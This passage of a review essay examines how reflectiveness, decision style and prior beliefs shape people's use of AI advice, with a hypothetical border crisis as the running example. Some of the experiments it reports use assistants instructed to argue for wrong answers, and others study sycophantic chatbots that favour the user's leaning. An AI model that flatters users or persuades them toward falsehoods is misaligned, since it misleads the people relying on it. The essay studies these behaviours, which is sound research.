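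These results don't rule out that reflective people are better at catching AI errors, because the analysis didn't separate the system's right recommendations from its wrong ones. The system was usually right, so someone who moved towards its recommendations would usually improve. Li and colleagues suggest that reflective people had noticed how accurate it was. That is possible, but participants received no feedback on the 30 patients, so they would have had to judge its accuracy from the cases alone.

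The measure of influence is also indirect. The researchers fitted a statistical model of how much weight each person gave each fact about a patient, then estimated how far the AI system had shifted those weights. Their model of how people judge patients without help predicted only 67 per cent of yes-or-no decisions correctly. About 50 participants received each kind of help, and they were divided among three styles, so the experiment could easily have missed a moderate difference. Still, a contradiction should prompt a reflective person to look again, and the researchers found no sign that reflective people responded to it differently.

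Evidence on who chooses to use AI is also mixed. Yu, Cheng and colleagues (2026), in *The efficiency-gain illusion*, gave 498 American adults four simple tasks each, such as adding 27 and 56 or summarising a short text, with the option of asking GPT-4o. People used it on 47 per cent of the tasks. Need for cognition did not predict use (p = 0.50), but attitude to AI did, with people who expected AI to improve their lives and work using it more. Need for cognition and attitude to AI were almost unrelated in this sample (a correlation of .07), so a favourable attitude to AI did not reflect a dislike of thinking.

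As in the puzzle experiments, participants described their attitudes after the tasks, so using the chatbot may have influenced their answers. The measure of use is also crude, because Yu and colleagues counted anyone who sent the chatbot even one message as a user. That includes people who only wanted to check an answer they had already worked out, as someone with a high need for cognition might. And enjoyment of thinking has little room to matter in tasks as easy as adding two numbers.

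Habit also seems to matter. In a further experiment with 592 people, Yu and colleagues had some participants do two tasks with AI and others do them alone. When everyone could then choose whether to use AI, the first group used it on 44.5 per cent of tasks and the second on 27.7 per cent. The difference remained after the researchers accounted for need for cognition. Officials who use a system like Maven every working day may therefore turn to it in a crisis partly out of habit, whatever their cognitive style.

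### Consistently wrong assistants

A puzzle with a one-line answer gives an AI system little chance to argue. *Do People Trust AI Assistants Even When They Are Consistently Wrong?* (Jones, Wong and colleagues, 2026) studied conversations instead. Participants answered 30 two-option questions, mostly about physics, probability and logic. One question was whether the Earth, shrunk to the size of a billiard ball, would be smoother than the ball. Participants then discussed five of the questions with an AI assistant instructed to argue for a particular answer. In the first four conversations, the assistant always argued for the correct answer in some groups and always for the wrong one in others. The fifth conversation tested how much this record mattered.

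In one of these experiments, 420 psychology students learned from the assistant's record only when they were told the correct answer after each conversation. For the final question, each student was given the one they had answered correctly with the most confidence, and the assistant argued for the wrong answer. Among students who had received feedback, 67 per cent abandoned their correct answer if the assistant had always been right before, compared with 21 per cent if it had always been wrong. Without feedback, the figures were 38 per cent for the accurate assistant and 48 per cent for the inaccurate one, a difference that could easily be chance.

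Some participants were suspicious anyway. In an earlier experiment without feedback, students rated the assistant that had always been wrong as making more errors than the one that had always been right (4.0 against 3.0 on a seven-point scale). Yet the two assistants were almost equally persuasive in the final conversation, at 89 and 90 per cent, so the students' doubts had not reduced their reliance on the assistant.

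When Jones and colleagues combined their first three experiments, all with students, they found that people with a higher need for cognition were harder to persuade. The assistant's success rate was 3.9 percentage points lower for each standard deviation increase in need for cognition, and the link remained after accounting for whether the assistant was arguing for a true or a false answer. The researchers had not preregistered this hypothesis, and need for cognition was one of ten parts of a questionnaire on susceptibility to persuasion. The result shows general resistance to persuasion, but not that people who like thinking resist false arguments more than true ones, which is what catching errors requires.

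Knowledge made a bigger difference than need for cognition. Among people who started with the right answer, the assistant's predicted rate of success in persuading them of a wrong one fell from 82 per cent for those who were 50 per cent confident to 60 per cent for those who were 90 per cent confident. That 22-point difference compares with about 4 points for a standard deviation in need for cognition. A 40-point difference in confidence isn't strictly comparable to a standard deviation, but the contrast suggests that knowing the subject protects people from a persuasive falsehood better than enjoying thinking does. When people were unsure, the assistant could move them almost as easily towards a wrong answer as towards a right one.

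### Using AI, being moved by it and catching its errors

Much of the apparent disagreement among these experiments arises because they measured different things. Yu and colleagues measured whether people consulted AI. Li and colleagues estimated how far people moved towards advice that was usually right, and Jones and colleagues measured how often an assistant persuaded people. Shaw and Nave come closest to measuring whether people caught errors, because they knew which answers were wrong and which participants had asked for them.

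Reflective thinking could plausibly explain all of these results. A reflective person may use a chatbot for trivial tasks as often as anyone else because nothing is at stake. She may follow an accurate system's recommendations more because she notices that they fit the evidence. When a chatbot gives her a wrong answer that she can check, she may check it and reject it. This explanation remains a guess because no experiment has followed the same people through all three situations.

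Being hard to persuade can also look like skill at catching errors. Suppose an AI system gets 80 of 100 yes-or-no questions right, and anyone who rejects its answer chooses the opposite one. A trusting official follows 90 per cent of its answers, whether right or wrong. She gets 72 right by following it and 2 by rejecting it, for a total of 74. A suspicious official follows only 70 per cent of its answers and is no better at spotting which are wrong. He rejects 6 of the 20 wrong answers, three times as many as she does, but gets only 62 questions right because he also rejects 24 right answers. An official who follows 90 per cent of the right answers and only half of the wrong ones gets 82.

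In an experiment that used only wrong advice, a suspicious official would score higher than a trusting one. To show that reflective people are good at catching errors, researchers need to find that they follow wrong advice less often without also following correct advice less often. Payment and feedback had this effect in the third puzzle experiment. The evidence on need for cognition is less complete. The pooled analysis shows that people with a high need for cognition rejected more wrong answers, but Shaw and Nave do not report how often these high scorers followed correct ones.

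The pooled analysis also counts rejecting advice as successful only if the person then solved the puzzle. This standard is sensible for puzzles, but it does not separate recognising an error from being able to correct it. Recognising the error may be enough for an official, who can doubt a forecast of an attack, ask for another satellite pass and leave the correct forecast to someone else.

### From puzzles to strategic judgement

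Reasoning puzzles are good for studying errors because everyone can agree on the answer and a person needs no outside information to find it. Someone who accepts "10 cents" as the answer to the bat-and-ball problem didn't check well enough, since a few seconds of addition would disprove it. The puzzles therefore show that people can accept a confident wrong answer even when it is easy to check. People probably won't catch more errors when checking takes more time and effort.

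But officials differ from the participants in ways that could shift the results in either direction. They know more about their subject and are accountable to others for their decisions. They may also be more suspicious of advice, like the national security professionals whom Logg and colleagues tested. Such officials might catch more of an AI system's errors but still make worse use of its advice overall. None of the experiments on reflective thinking described here tested officials or involved a strategic decision.

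Whether reflection helps people detect wrong advice also depends on the kind of error. The chatbot in the puzzle experiments always made the mistake that human intuition would make, so people who distrusted their own first answer had a good chance of distrusting the chatbot's. An AI system that assesses troop movements might fail because half its images are two days old, or because an adversary has fed it false signals. Reflecting on the number it displays won't reveal either problem. Officials with a high need for cognition may be more likely to ask where the number came from, but to find the problem they also need access to the images and someone who can interpret them.

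Deliberate deception is even harder to detect. Even with feedback, students in the first experiment by Jones and colleagues could not tell whether the assistant had made honest mistakes or had instructions to mislead them, and they gave the two explanations almost the same rating. A ministry would want to know the difference, because a mistake calls for a correction, while deception means that an enemy may have access to the system.

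Feedback helped people most in these experiments, but strategic work mostly lacks it. Jones and colleagues point out that feedback outside the laboratory often arrives late, or depends on so many causes that nobody can tell whether the advice was at fault, and that some political questions never get a decisive answer. Suppose the minister in the border crisis puts the army on alert because an AI system has warned of an attack, and no attack comes. The warning may have been wrong, or the alert may have deterred the neighbour, so a careful official would learn as little from the outcome as a careless one.

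Even when outcomes are clear, decision-makers learn slowly from them if the advice is a probability. If a system gives a 70 per cent chance that a troop movement is an exercise, and it turns out to be an attack, the system may have been well calibrated, because attacks should follow 30 per cent of such forecasts. To have an 80 per cent chance of distinguishing a system that is right 70 per cent of the time from one that is right half the time, at the usual level of statistical significance, a ministry would need about 47 independent cases. A crisis cell may see only a handful in a year, and the developer may have updated the software by then.

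Many strategic decisions also have no agreed right answer. For example, an experimenter could not mark either the defence adviser or the diplomat wrong about mobilising. Shaw and Nave acknowledge that their puzzles capture one specific form of thinking, and call for tests with probabilistic and moral judgements. In those tasks, a reflective person could put effort into defending a view as easily as into testing it.

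## Decision-making style and willingness to delegate

An official who doesn't want to weigh an AI system's advice can let the system decide. People may delegate, or refuse to, for reasons unrelated to how accurate they think the system is.

Suppose an official believes that she would get 15 decisions in 100 wrong and that an AI system would get 10 wrong. Delegating would avoid 5 mistakes, but if she values deciding for herself as much as avoiding 8, she will keep the decisions. Her colleague also expects to get 15 wrong, but he thinks the system would get 20 wrong. He expects his superiors to blame him only 60 per cent as much for the system's mistakes as for his own. Delegating would therefore bring him as much blame as 12 of his own mistakes (20 × 0.6), so he delegates even though he thinks the system is less accurate than he is.

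### Control, blame and the wish not to decide

In *Choose Your Agent* (2026), a study of negotiation, participants who preferred an AI adviser wrote that they wanted to keep "full control", while those who preferred an AI delegate wanted to save effort. Some participants may have kept control because they doubted the AI's competence, since the instructions deliberately did not reveal how well it negotiated, and people who trusted it more beforehand made more use of every kind of help. Antoniou (2025), in *Understanding the Source of Algorithmic Aversion*, separates these two motives: the belief that an algorithm is less able, and a dislike of choosing one whatever its ability.

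People may also want control over only part of a task. In *What to Delegate, What to Preserve* (2026), a survey of 289 American adults about 45 everyday and work situations, many respondents were happy for AI to do much of the work if they kept the final say. How much control people want also depends on what they gain by giving it up. In three experiments reported by Schaap, 841 participants weighed control against benefits, and did so differently for financial and romantic decisions.

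*The Hidden Effects of Algorithmic Recommendations* (Albright, 2025) provides evidence about blame from real officials, bail judges in Kentucky. The judges received the same algorithmic predictions throughout but an explicit recommendation only in some cases. A recommendation to be lenient increased lenient decisions by 30 to 40 per cent in marginal cases. Because the predictions were the same, the recommendation added no information about the defendant's risk. Albright suggests that a mistake has milder consequences for a judge when the algorithm recommended the same decision. The results fit that explanation but don't prove it, since judges might also take a recommendation as a sign of how much risk the authorities consider acceptable.

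Judges who hope for such protection may not get it from the public. *The Paradox of Algorithms and Blame on Public Decision-makers* describes two preregistered survey experiments on three representative American samples. The researchers expected an algorithm's recommendation to change how much people blamed a judge who followed or rejected it, but found no support for this. This result is compatible with the earlier study, because judges act on the blame they expect, and they may worry more about blame from a newspaper or a superior than from the average survey respondent.

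Other people may delegate because they find deciding unpleasant. *Blame the Machine?*, a study of personnel decisions, cites earlier research in which people who delegated a decision shed the mental burden as well as the responsibility. Ikeda's *Inconsistent advice by ChatGPT influences decision making in various areas* (2024) reports two studies with 1,925 participants, in which people who feared being wrong were more easily swayed by advice from both experts and AI. This tendency was unrelated to their trust in AI, which suggests that they wanted reassurance from any source. Hüholt (2026) reports that people facing a moral decision were more eager to hand it to an AI system than to another person.

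People who hate making decisions can put them off or delegate them. As long as they can wait, they do not need to delegate, so an avoidant style might predict delegation mainly when a deadline rules out delay.

### The executive study

Philip Meissner and Christoph Keding of ESCP Business School in Berlin studied how senior executives differ in their response to AI advice. For *The Human Factor in AI-Based Decision-Making* (MIT Sloan Management Review, 2021), they asked 140 American executives whether they would invest in a new technology that might open up business opportunities. They told all of them that an AI system for evaluating such opportunities had recommended investing. The executives then said how likely they were to invest, how much money they would commit and how much input they wanted from AI. The decision was hypothetical, according to CIO Dive, which interviewed both researchers.

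The article describes four decision-making styles: rational, dependent, avoidant and a combined "intuitive-spontaneous" style. The researchers do not name their questionnaire, but they cite a British study of the General Decision-Making Style inventory, so they probably used some version of it. That inventory treats intuitive and spontaneous as separate styles. The researchers do not give the executives' scores.

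Depending on their style, some executives invested up to 18 per cent more than others on the same advice. Rational executives seemed reluctant to lose autonomy, while avoidant ones were happy to let AI take responsibility. Meissner and Keding conclude that executives fall into three types:

- **Sceptics** don't follow the AI system's recommendation. They are analytical, want to understand the details before committing themselves, and dislike relying on a black box.
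- **Interactors** treat AI as one source among many and balance its advice against their own judgement.
- **Delegators** largely transfer the decision to AI, partly to reduce their personal risk. If the investment fails, they can point to the recommendation.

The 18 per cent figure is weaker evidence about the use of AI than it looks, because the article reports no comparison group that decided without advice. A cautious executive who would have invested $8 million without advice might raise this to $10 million because of the AI system's recommendation, while a bolder one might ignore it and invest the $11.8 million he had already planned. He would then invest 18 per cent more than she does, even though only she followed the AI system. In a press release from MIT Sloan Management Review (2021), Keding says that the same patterns of behaviour hold whether or not AI is involved. If so, some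 of the gap may reflect how readily different executives spend money.

The system also advised every participant to invest, so an executive who was wary of new technology would have looked sceptical of AI. Had the system advised against investing, the same executive might have followed the advice and looked willing to delegate. Researchers would need to vary the recommendation to separate caution from distrust of AI.

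In an experiment reported in *Managerial overreliance on AI-augmented decision-making processes*, Keding and Meissner (2021) gave 150 senior executives an investment scenario and found that they considered AI advice more trustworthy than human advice. The executives also thought more highly of decisions made with AI advice, partly because the process seemed more structured. This makes it less likely that executives are sceptical of AI in general, but the reported analysis compares advisers rather than decision-making styles.

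Neither result shows who used the advice well, because the investment had no correct answer and no outcome followed. Meissner and Keding warn that sceptics may overestimate their own judgement and that delegators may take unjustified risks. Both warnings are reasonable, but if the technology had turned out worthless, the sceptics would have been right to keep their money. For the same reason, the word "overreliance" in the title of the related experiment is stronger than the evidence supports.

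### Three types or a sliding scale

The three types would be distinct groups if most executives fit one of three patterns and few fell in between. The article reports no test for this and does not explain how the researchers assigned executives to types. If willingness to delegate rises gradually from one executive to the next, the researchers could just as easily have divided them into two types or five. On a scale from 0 to 100 with cutoffs at 33 and 67, for example, executives scoring 66 and 68 would get different labels, while those scoring 68 and 100 would get the same one.

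Psychological research on the underlying styles makes a sliding scale more likely. The inventory gives each person a separate score for every style, so someone can be both rational and avoidant. Bedwell (2025), in *Decision-Making Styles and Models of Decision-Making*, notes that people can move between styles or have a primary and a secondary one. The styles also overlap. *A systematic review and meta-analysis of the association between age and degrees of avoidant decision-making style* lists 13 studies that correlated avoidant with dependent scores, and 11 found correlations between .23 and .44.

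Nobody seems to have repeated the executive study with the same measures. Mei, Pang and colleagues (2025) ran the closest test in *Passing the Buck to AI*, with preregistered hypotheses and 810 volunteers aged 12 to 90 from 69 countries. They used the Melbourne Decision-Making Questionnaire, which measures how people cope with the stress of deciding, instead of the style inventory. Its buck-passing scale measures the tendency to leave decisions to others, with items such as "I prefer that people who are better informed decide for me." This is arguably closer to delegation than the inventory's avoidant scale, which mostly measures delay. The questionnaire's vigilance scale measures how thoroughly people search for information before deciding, which resembles the rational style.

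Participants judged whether ten statements about food were facts or myths, such as the claim that pregnant women should eat for two. For each statement, they could ask to see ChatGPT's verdict and then its explanation. The researchers warned them that the AI could be wrong and arranged for it to be wrong on four of the ten.

People with high buck-passing scores looked at the verdict 33 per cent of the time, compared with 25 per cent for those with low scores. They were also more likely to say they had relied on the AI most or all of the time (20 per cent against 12). When they opened the explanation, they spent less time on it. The average was 14 seconds, and each extra point on the 12-point buck-passing scale was associated with 0.4 seconds less.

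These differences are consistent with the finding about avoidant executives, but they are small. After Mei and colleagues accounted for age, education, knowledge of nutrition and opinion of AI, the link between buck-passing and looking at the verdict fell just short of statistical significance (p = 0.06). Self-rated knowledge had a larger effect than buck-passing. The odds of looking were about 1.8 times as high for people who rated their knowledge of nutrition as average as for those who rated it above average, while a one-standard-deviation increase in buck-passing multiplied the odds by about 1.16.

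The study's three style scores together explained only 0.6 per cent of the variation in whether people looked. Adding other consistent differences between participants and between statements raised this to 47 per cent. So people probably differ reliably in how readily they turn to AI, but knowing their decision-making style would hardly help a ministry predict who will.

The result for rational executives received less support. Vigilant people looked at the AI's verdict about as often as others and reported relying on it about as much, but they spent about half a second longer reading its explanations for each point on the vigilance scale. This fits the idea that analytical people want details before they commit, but not the claim that they resist using AI. However, looking up a verdict on a food myth takes away very little autonomy, so a rational person has less reason to resist than an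 executive with a budget to defend.

The experiment also measured consultation better than delegation. After seeing the AI's verdict, participants could delegate the decision by pressing a button to adopt it, but hardly anyone did. Most chose "fact" or "myth" themselves, although they agreed with the AI on 83 per cent of the statements for which they had seen its verdict.

Unlike the executive study, this one had right answers. Accuracy did not differ significantly by style, at 68 per cent for high buck-passers and 71 per cent for low ones. The AI's own accuracy mattered far more:

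| | Correct after seeing the AI's verdict | Correct without seeing it |
|---|---|---|
| **AI right** | 90% | 84% |
| **AI wrong** | 23% | 57% |

With six right verdicts and four wrong ones, these rates give about 63 per cent correct for people who looked and 73 per cent for those who didn't. But ChatGPT's original answers were wrong on only 3 of the 30 statements in the full set. At that error rate, people who looked would be correct 83 per cent of the time, and those who didn't 81 per cent. The comparison is rough, because people probably looked more often when they were unsure. Still, it suggests that whether delegating to AI is a good habit depends on how often the system is wrong.

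Even the small effect of buck-passing may not be due to decision-making style. *Incremental Validity of Decision-Making Styles in Predicting Real-Life and Work-Related Outcomes* found that among employed adults the effects of style shrank once the researchers accounted for personality. Buck-passing in the food experiment also correlated strongly (.59) with hypervigilance, a rushed and anxious way of deciding. An anxious person might consult AI, colleagues and search engines alike, and researchers who measured only style would mistake the effect of anxiety for an effect of style.

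### From executives to officials

Avoiding blame is probably a stronger motive for officials than for the executives in the study, who had nothing to lose. In the invented border crisis, the AI system estimates a 70 per cent chance of an exercise. An official who recommends waiting can cite that estimate to an inquiry if the neighbour attacks, but she has no such defence if she recommends an alert and it provokes a clash. An official who fears blame might therefore follow the system even when she doubts it. The Kentucky judges may have behaved similarly, but Albright did not measure their decision-making styles, so nobody knows whether the avoidant ones responded more.

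Where the rules require a person to approve a decision, a government official can't openly delegate it to an AI system, but he can approve every recommendation without reading the evidence, and the record would still show that he decided. To identify officials who delegate this way, researchers would have to measure how long each official spends on a recommendation and what he opens before signing. Officials can also pass a hard decision to a superior or another department, an option that the investment scenario did not offer. An avoidant official might send the problem to the minister and never consider delegating it to the AI system.

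Hierarchies also affect how much control people give up by using AI. *Adopting AI* (2023) cites research showing that people delegate a task to an algorithm more easily when they have already handed it to someone else. A minister who has always relied on analysts to count brigades gives up little control if software counts them instead, but she may never have let anyone else decide whether to mobilise. She could therefore be willing to delegate the count to AI but sceptical of its advice on mobilising, without any change in her decision-making style.

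The finding that rational executives are reluctant to give up autonomy is the hardest to apply to officials. An executive who insists on understanding a recommendation may simply like being in charge, but an official may need the reasons, whatever her decision-making style, to justify the decision to a court or a parliamentary committee. Researchers could tell the two motives apart by giving officials the same recommendation for a decision they must later explain and for one they need not explain.

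## Prior beliefs and the reinterpretation of advice

An official who makes the decision herself still has to interpret the advice, and her existing beliefs can shape how she does so. In the invented border crisis, the official who had long expected an attack took the AI system's 30 per cent estimate as support for his view.

He could have reached this conclusion in three steps. First, he judges the system by whether it agrees with him. He would have praised it if it had rated an attack as likely, but he remembers its past mistakes because it rated an exercise as more likely. Second, he interprets ambiguous evidence in favour of his view, taking fuel trucks near the border as signs of an invasion although they fit an exercise equally well. Third, he stops searching once he has enough to support his view, so he never opens the file showing that the neighbour holds exercises there every spring.

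### Evidence for each step

Professionals seem to judge AI advice partly by whether they agree with it. Bashkirova and Krpan (2024), in *Confirmation bias in AI-assisted decision-making*, gave mental-health professionals and psychology students case descriptions with recommendations from a mock AI system. Participants trusted and accepted the recommendations more when these matched their own diagnosis. Those who claimed more expertise were more sceptical of recommendations that didn't match, which could be bias or a sensible use of what they knew. People may also seek out advisers who agree with them. In *Right Advice, Wrong Reasons* (2026), participants choosing AI advisers for new tasks shifted towards those that had recommended decisions in line with their values.

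People's tendency to read advice as supporting what they already believe is harder to observe. *When Two Wrongs Don't Make a Right* (Rosbach, Kießig and colleagues, 2024) describes a study in which participants decided whether to admit or discharge cancer patients with COVID-19. They used the AI system's explanations to justify decisions they had already made, but kept their views when the explanations contradicted them. In another experiment, cited in *What's the Difference?* (Röthlingshöfer, Löffler and colleagues, 2026), people bet on their own judgements and could change the bet after seeing a partner's. They took account of how strongly the partner agreed with them, but not how strongly the partner disagreed. An official who treated an AI system the same way would find a 90 per cent forecast more reassuring than a 60 per cent one if both supported her view, but would dismiss both equally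 if they contradicted it. *How AI Responses Shape User Beliefs* (2025) found that some people even misread which side the AI had taken.

People with a firm view may stop looking for information too early. Rosbach and colleagues cite a study in which 13 per cent of psychiatrists looked mainly for information that supported their first diagnosis, and were more likely to end up with a wrong one. Most did not search this way, so the habit probably varies a good deal between people. In a study of doctors assessing ear infections, almost none changed a wrong diagnosis when an AI system confirmed it, and these cases made up two-thirds of all the errors. The doctors may not have been biased, because anyone has less reason to look again when a second opinion agrees. People without a firm view may stop early too. In *AI advice suppresses people's willingness to say "I don't know"* (2026), participants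 with access to AI advice admitted ignorance less often and were more confident. When nothing was at stake, their accuracy was also about 18 percentage points lower.

Rosbach and colleagues tested what happens when an expert and an AI system make the same mistake. They asked 28 pathologists to estimate the percentage of tumour cells in 20 images, first alone and then, two weeks later, with an AI system's figure. The closer the system's error was to a pathologist's own earlier error, the more closely the second estimate matched the system's figure. Some of this could happen without bias, since a pathologist who overestimates the same image twice will be close to an AI figure that is also too high, even if she ignores it. But participants also became more confident when the system's figure agreed with their earlier judgement. Health Education England warns clinicians about this kind of uncritical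 acceptance and about its opposite, "rejection bias", in which they dismiss AI advice without due consideration because it contradicts their intuition.

### Selective adherence in public-sector decisions

Saar Alon-Barkat and Madalina Busuioc tested selective adherence directly in three experiments in the Netherlands, published in 2023. In the first, 605 Dutch adults made a personnel decision about teachers after seeing a prediction of the teachers' performance, from either an algorithm or a human expert, and other evidence that contradicted it. Participants were no more likely to follow the algorithm than the expert, and a second experiment with 904 people gave the same result. Alon-Barkat and Busuioc therefore found no evidence of automation bias, in the sense of deferring more to machines than to people, although this comparison can't show whether participants relied too much on both.

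The second experiment also varied the teachers' ethnic background. Participants were more likely to follow a prediction of poor performance when the teacher belonged to a negatively stereotyped minority. The pattern was about as strong for the human expert's advice as for the algorithm's, so it seems to reflect how people use advice in general rather than a reaction to AI. This is a problem for governments that adopt algorithms to remove human prejudice, because prejudice can still affect which predictions officials believe. American experiments cited in *The Flaws of Policies Requiring Human Oversight of Government Algorithms* (2021) also found racial bias in how people used algorithmic advice.

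For the third experiment, Alon-Barkat and Busuioc recruited 1,345 civil servants. They again found no automation bias, but this time no selective adherence either. The experiment took place shortly after the Dutch childcare benefits scandal, in which the tax authorities, relying partly on an algorithm, had wrongly accused thousands of parents of fraud, many of them from ethnic minorities. Alon-Barkat and Busuioc suggest that the scandal had made civil servants more alert to discrimination. This is plausible, but they had no comparable group from before the scandal. The civil servants may also have guessed the purpose of the experiment and answered accordingly, or civil servants may be less prone to selective adherence than the public.

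These experiments support selective adherence among the public but not among officials. The prior beliefs involved were also unusual, because a teacher's ethnicity should have had no bearing on the decision, whereas an official's view that a neighbouring state is aggressive may rest on years of evidence. Because the experiments compared advisers and teachers rather than participants' cognitive styles, they can't show who is most likely to adhere selectively.

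### Need for closure and open-mindedness

Research on need for closure offers a prediction about who reinterprets advice, and when. In *Motivated Closing of the Mind* (1996), Kruglanski and Webster describe two tendencies in people who badly want a firm answer. They "seize" on early information that promises one, then "freeze" on the answer they reach and resist anything that would reopen the question. They can therefore be unusually easy to influence until they form a view, and unusually resistant after that.

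In an earlier experiment with Klem (1993), Kruglanski and Webster had people discuss a legal case, some of them next to a noisy printer meant to increase their need for closure. The noise made participants more resistant to their partner's arguments if they had already received enough information to form an opinion, and easier to persuade if they hadn't.

If AI advice works the same way, its timing matters a great deal. An official with a high need for closure who sees the 70 per cent estimate at the start of the hour may seize on it and recommend waiting. If she has already heard a general predict an attack, she may freeze on his view and explain the estimate away. An experiment that mixed the two situations could find no average effect of need for closure, even if the effect was strong in each, because the opposite effects could cancel out.

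There is little direct evidence on AI advice. Shaw and Nave found a weak link between need for closure and adopting a chatbot's answer. This looks like seizing, since few people have a settled view about a puzzle they have just read. Yang and Li (2022), in *The Effects of Need for Cognitive Closure and Advice Quality*, studied need for closure together with good and bad advice. Novice investors made predictions about 30 Chinese shares, but their advice came from human experts. A similar experiment with AI advice, in which some participants had to commit to a prediction before seeing it, would test both seizing and freezing.

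The myside-bias paradox that Stanovich and Toplak describe gives reason to doubt that actively open-minded thinking protects against freezing, though one would expect it to. *An Experimental Comparison of Cognitive Forcing Functions for Execution Plans* (2026) measured actively open-minded thinking and need for cognition in a 214-person experiment on AI-assisted writing, but it used the scores as background on the participants, and the tasks were knowledge work in which nobody had a prior conviction to defend.

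### Whether reflective people correct their biases or defend them

Researchers disagree about whether careful thinking reduces this kind of bias. Dan Kahan, a law professor at Yale, argues that people use their reasoning skills to protect beliefs that matter to their political or cultural group, so better reasoners can become more polarised. Gordon Pennycook and David Rand argue that people go wrong mostly because they don't think enough.

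Kahan, Peters and colleagues tested the first idea in *Motivated Numeracy and Enlightened Self-Government* (2017), with 1,111 American adults. Some saw data on a skin cream, in which 223 patients who used it got better and 75 got worse, while 107 who didn't use it got better and 21 got worse. Users did worse than non-users, since 75 per cent of them improved compared with 84 per cent, but the cream can seem to work at a glance because 223 is the biggest number. Other participants saw the same numbers presented as data on gun control and crime. People who were good with numbers did better on the skin cream, but on gun control they did better mainly when the correct answer suited their politics, so the partisan gap was widest among the most numerate. Attempts to repeat this result have had mixed success. Numeracy is also not the same as cognitive reflection, although Kahan had reported a similar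 pattern for the Cognitive Reflection Test in 2013.

In *Lazy, Not Biased* (2019), Pennycook and Rand asked 3,446 people to judge the accuracy of real and fake news headlines. Those who scored higher on the Cognitive Reflection Test were better at telling real headlines from fake ones, even when the fake headlines favoured their own side. If reflective people used their skill mainly to defend their politics, they should have been more willing to believe such headlines.

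Although the researchers disagree, their results can be reconciled. Many fake headlines are implausible to anyone who stops to think, whereas the gun-control table has a tempting first reading, and people who like that reading have no obvious reason to check it. A numerate partisan who calculates the percentages only when she dislikes the first reading is both lazy and biased, but she may also have good reason to doubt that reading. Tappin, Pennycook and Rand (2020) point out that people with different political motives usually also have different prior beliefs, so an experiment that compares partisans can't easily separate wanting a conclusion from already having grounds to expect it.

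The two theories make different predictions about AI advice. Suppose an AI system wrongly forecasts an attack, and two officials who already expect an attack see the forecast. Pennycook and Rand's account implies that the more reflective official is more likely to catch the error. Kahan's implies that she may accept it without question and instead scrutinize correct forecasts that she dislikes. To compare the theories, researchers would need to give people right and wrong advice, some of it welcome and some unwelcome. Pennycook and Rand would expect reflection to widen the gap between how often people accept right and wrong advice, while Kahan would expect it to widen the gap between welcome and unwelcome advice, though it could widen both.

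DiGiuseppe and Robison (2026), in *Perceived Political Bias in LLMs Reduces Persuasive Abilities*, recruited 2,144 Americans who held a belief about economic policy that most academic economists reject, such as that rent control is beneficial. Each had a three-round conversation with ChatGPT, which argued for the economists' view. Some had first read a warning that ChatGPT's training data leaned towards the opposing party. The strongest version of this warning reduced persuasion by 28 per cent, and the share of people who completely reversed their view fell from 34.4 to 22.1 per cent.

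People who had read the strongest warning wrote more and argued more, and showed little sign of simply dismissing the chatbot. DiGiuseppe and Robison see this as motivated reasoning, which fits Kahan's account, in which people put effort into resisting. But the warning also gave people a legitimate reason to question the chatbot's claims, and the effect was not clearly larger among strong partisans, for whom identity should matter most. The experiment did not measure cognitive reflection, so it can't show whether reflective people resisted more.

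Kahan's prediction seems more likely to hold when an assessment is ambiguous and officials have publicly committed to a view. Pennycook and Rand's prediction seems more likely to hold when officials can check the claim, for example by looking at the dates on the satellite images.

### Chatbots that agree or disagree with the user

Recent experiments show that people often change a view they have little invested in when AI contradicts it. Röthlingshöfer and colleagues gave 81 laypeople eight descriptions of symptoms, with three possible diagnoses for each. After choosing a diagnosis, participants heard an AI voice that either supported or contradicted it. They changed their answer in 45.7 per cent of cases when the AI contradicted them and in 1.2 per cent when it agreed. Their confidence rose after agreement and hardly changed after contradiction.

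Röthlingshöfer and colleagues call this confirmation bias, but the difference in how often people changed their answers is weak evidence for it. People have little reason to change an answer that an adviser supports, and switching almost half the time suggests they were open to contradiction. The confidence scores are also hard to interpret, because people who switched were rating a different diagnosis the second time. And no diagnosis counted as correct, so the experiment can't show whether switching was wise.

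Officials might be much less willing to switch than the participants, who had held their views about imaginary patients for perhaps a minute. Röthlingshöfer and colleagues draw on a review by the psychologist Raymond Nickerson to list conditions that strengthen confirmation bias, including firm commitment to a belief, ambiguous evidence and a personal motive to reach a particular conclusion. An official who has warned of an attack for months has a reputation to protect, and evidence about an adversary's intentions is nearly always ambiguous.

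Many chatbots also adjust what they write to suit the user, a tendency called sycophancy. Conlon and Schwardmann (2026), in *AI Sycophancy and Decisions*, tested whether this makes people's choices more extreme. They gave 1,500 participants ten decisions each, drawn from a set of 30 that included investing money, forecasting the stock market and supporting public policies. Participants said which way they were leaning, and then either decided alone or first talked to a chatbot. The standard chatbot gave 63 per cent more arguments for the user's leaning than against it. Yet conversations with it brought the choices of people with opposite leanings closer together, by 0.22 standard deviations on average. Conlon and Schwardmann also surveyed 249 experts, 82.3 per cent of whom predicted that the chatbot would move these choices further apart.

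This is probably because even a flattering chatbot mentions facts and counterarguments that the user had overlooked. In tasks with a correct answer, talking to the chatbot made people slightly more accurate. When the researchers instructed it to be more sycophantic, talking to it no longer brought people's choices measurably closer together than having no conversation, but it didn't drive them apart either. These averages could hide a minority who became more extreme, and Conlon and Schwardmann asked people for their leanings only moments before the conversation. Their results are good reason to doubt that agreeable AI always entrenches people's views, but they are weaker evidence about officials with long-held positions.

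*A Rational Analysis of the Effects of Sycophantic AI* (2026) shows mathematically that a system that selects evidence to fit its user's views can mislead even an unbiased person. Suppose an official thinks an attack is 60 per cent likely and asks an AI system for relevant reports. It returns one about fuel trucks, which she considers twice as likely to appear before an attack as before an exercise. If the system chose the report impartially, she should raise her estimate to 75 per cent. But if it looked only for reports that fit her view, and would have found one whether an attack or an exercise was coming, she has no new evidence and should stay at 60. If she doesn't know this and assumes the choice was impartial, she will move to 75 anyway and be too confident, even though she reasoned correctly from what she saw.

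*Beyond the Monolithic Interface* (2026) cites a study in which people resisted opposing views less when they came from chatbots than from humans, because they considered chatbots less biased and less intent on persuading them. That perception could help an official accept an unwelcome but accurate warning, but it could also make her slower to suspect that a system's evidence has been selected to please her.

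### When discounting surprising advice is rational

People can doubt unwelcome advice for reasons other than protecting a belief, because a surprising claim is also evidence about how reliable its source is. Someone who saw a thermometer read 45 degrees on a winter morning in Oslo would sensibly conclude that it was broken.

The same reasoning applies to an AI system whose reliability is uncertain. Suppose an official puts the chance of an attack at 5 per cent. She thinks there is an 80 per cent chance that the system works properly, in which case it is right 90 per cent of the time whether or not an attack is coming. Otherwise it is faulty, and its forecasts are no better than coin tosses. The system then forecasts an attack.

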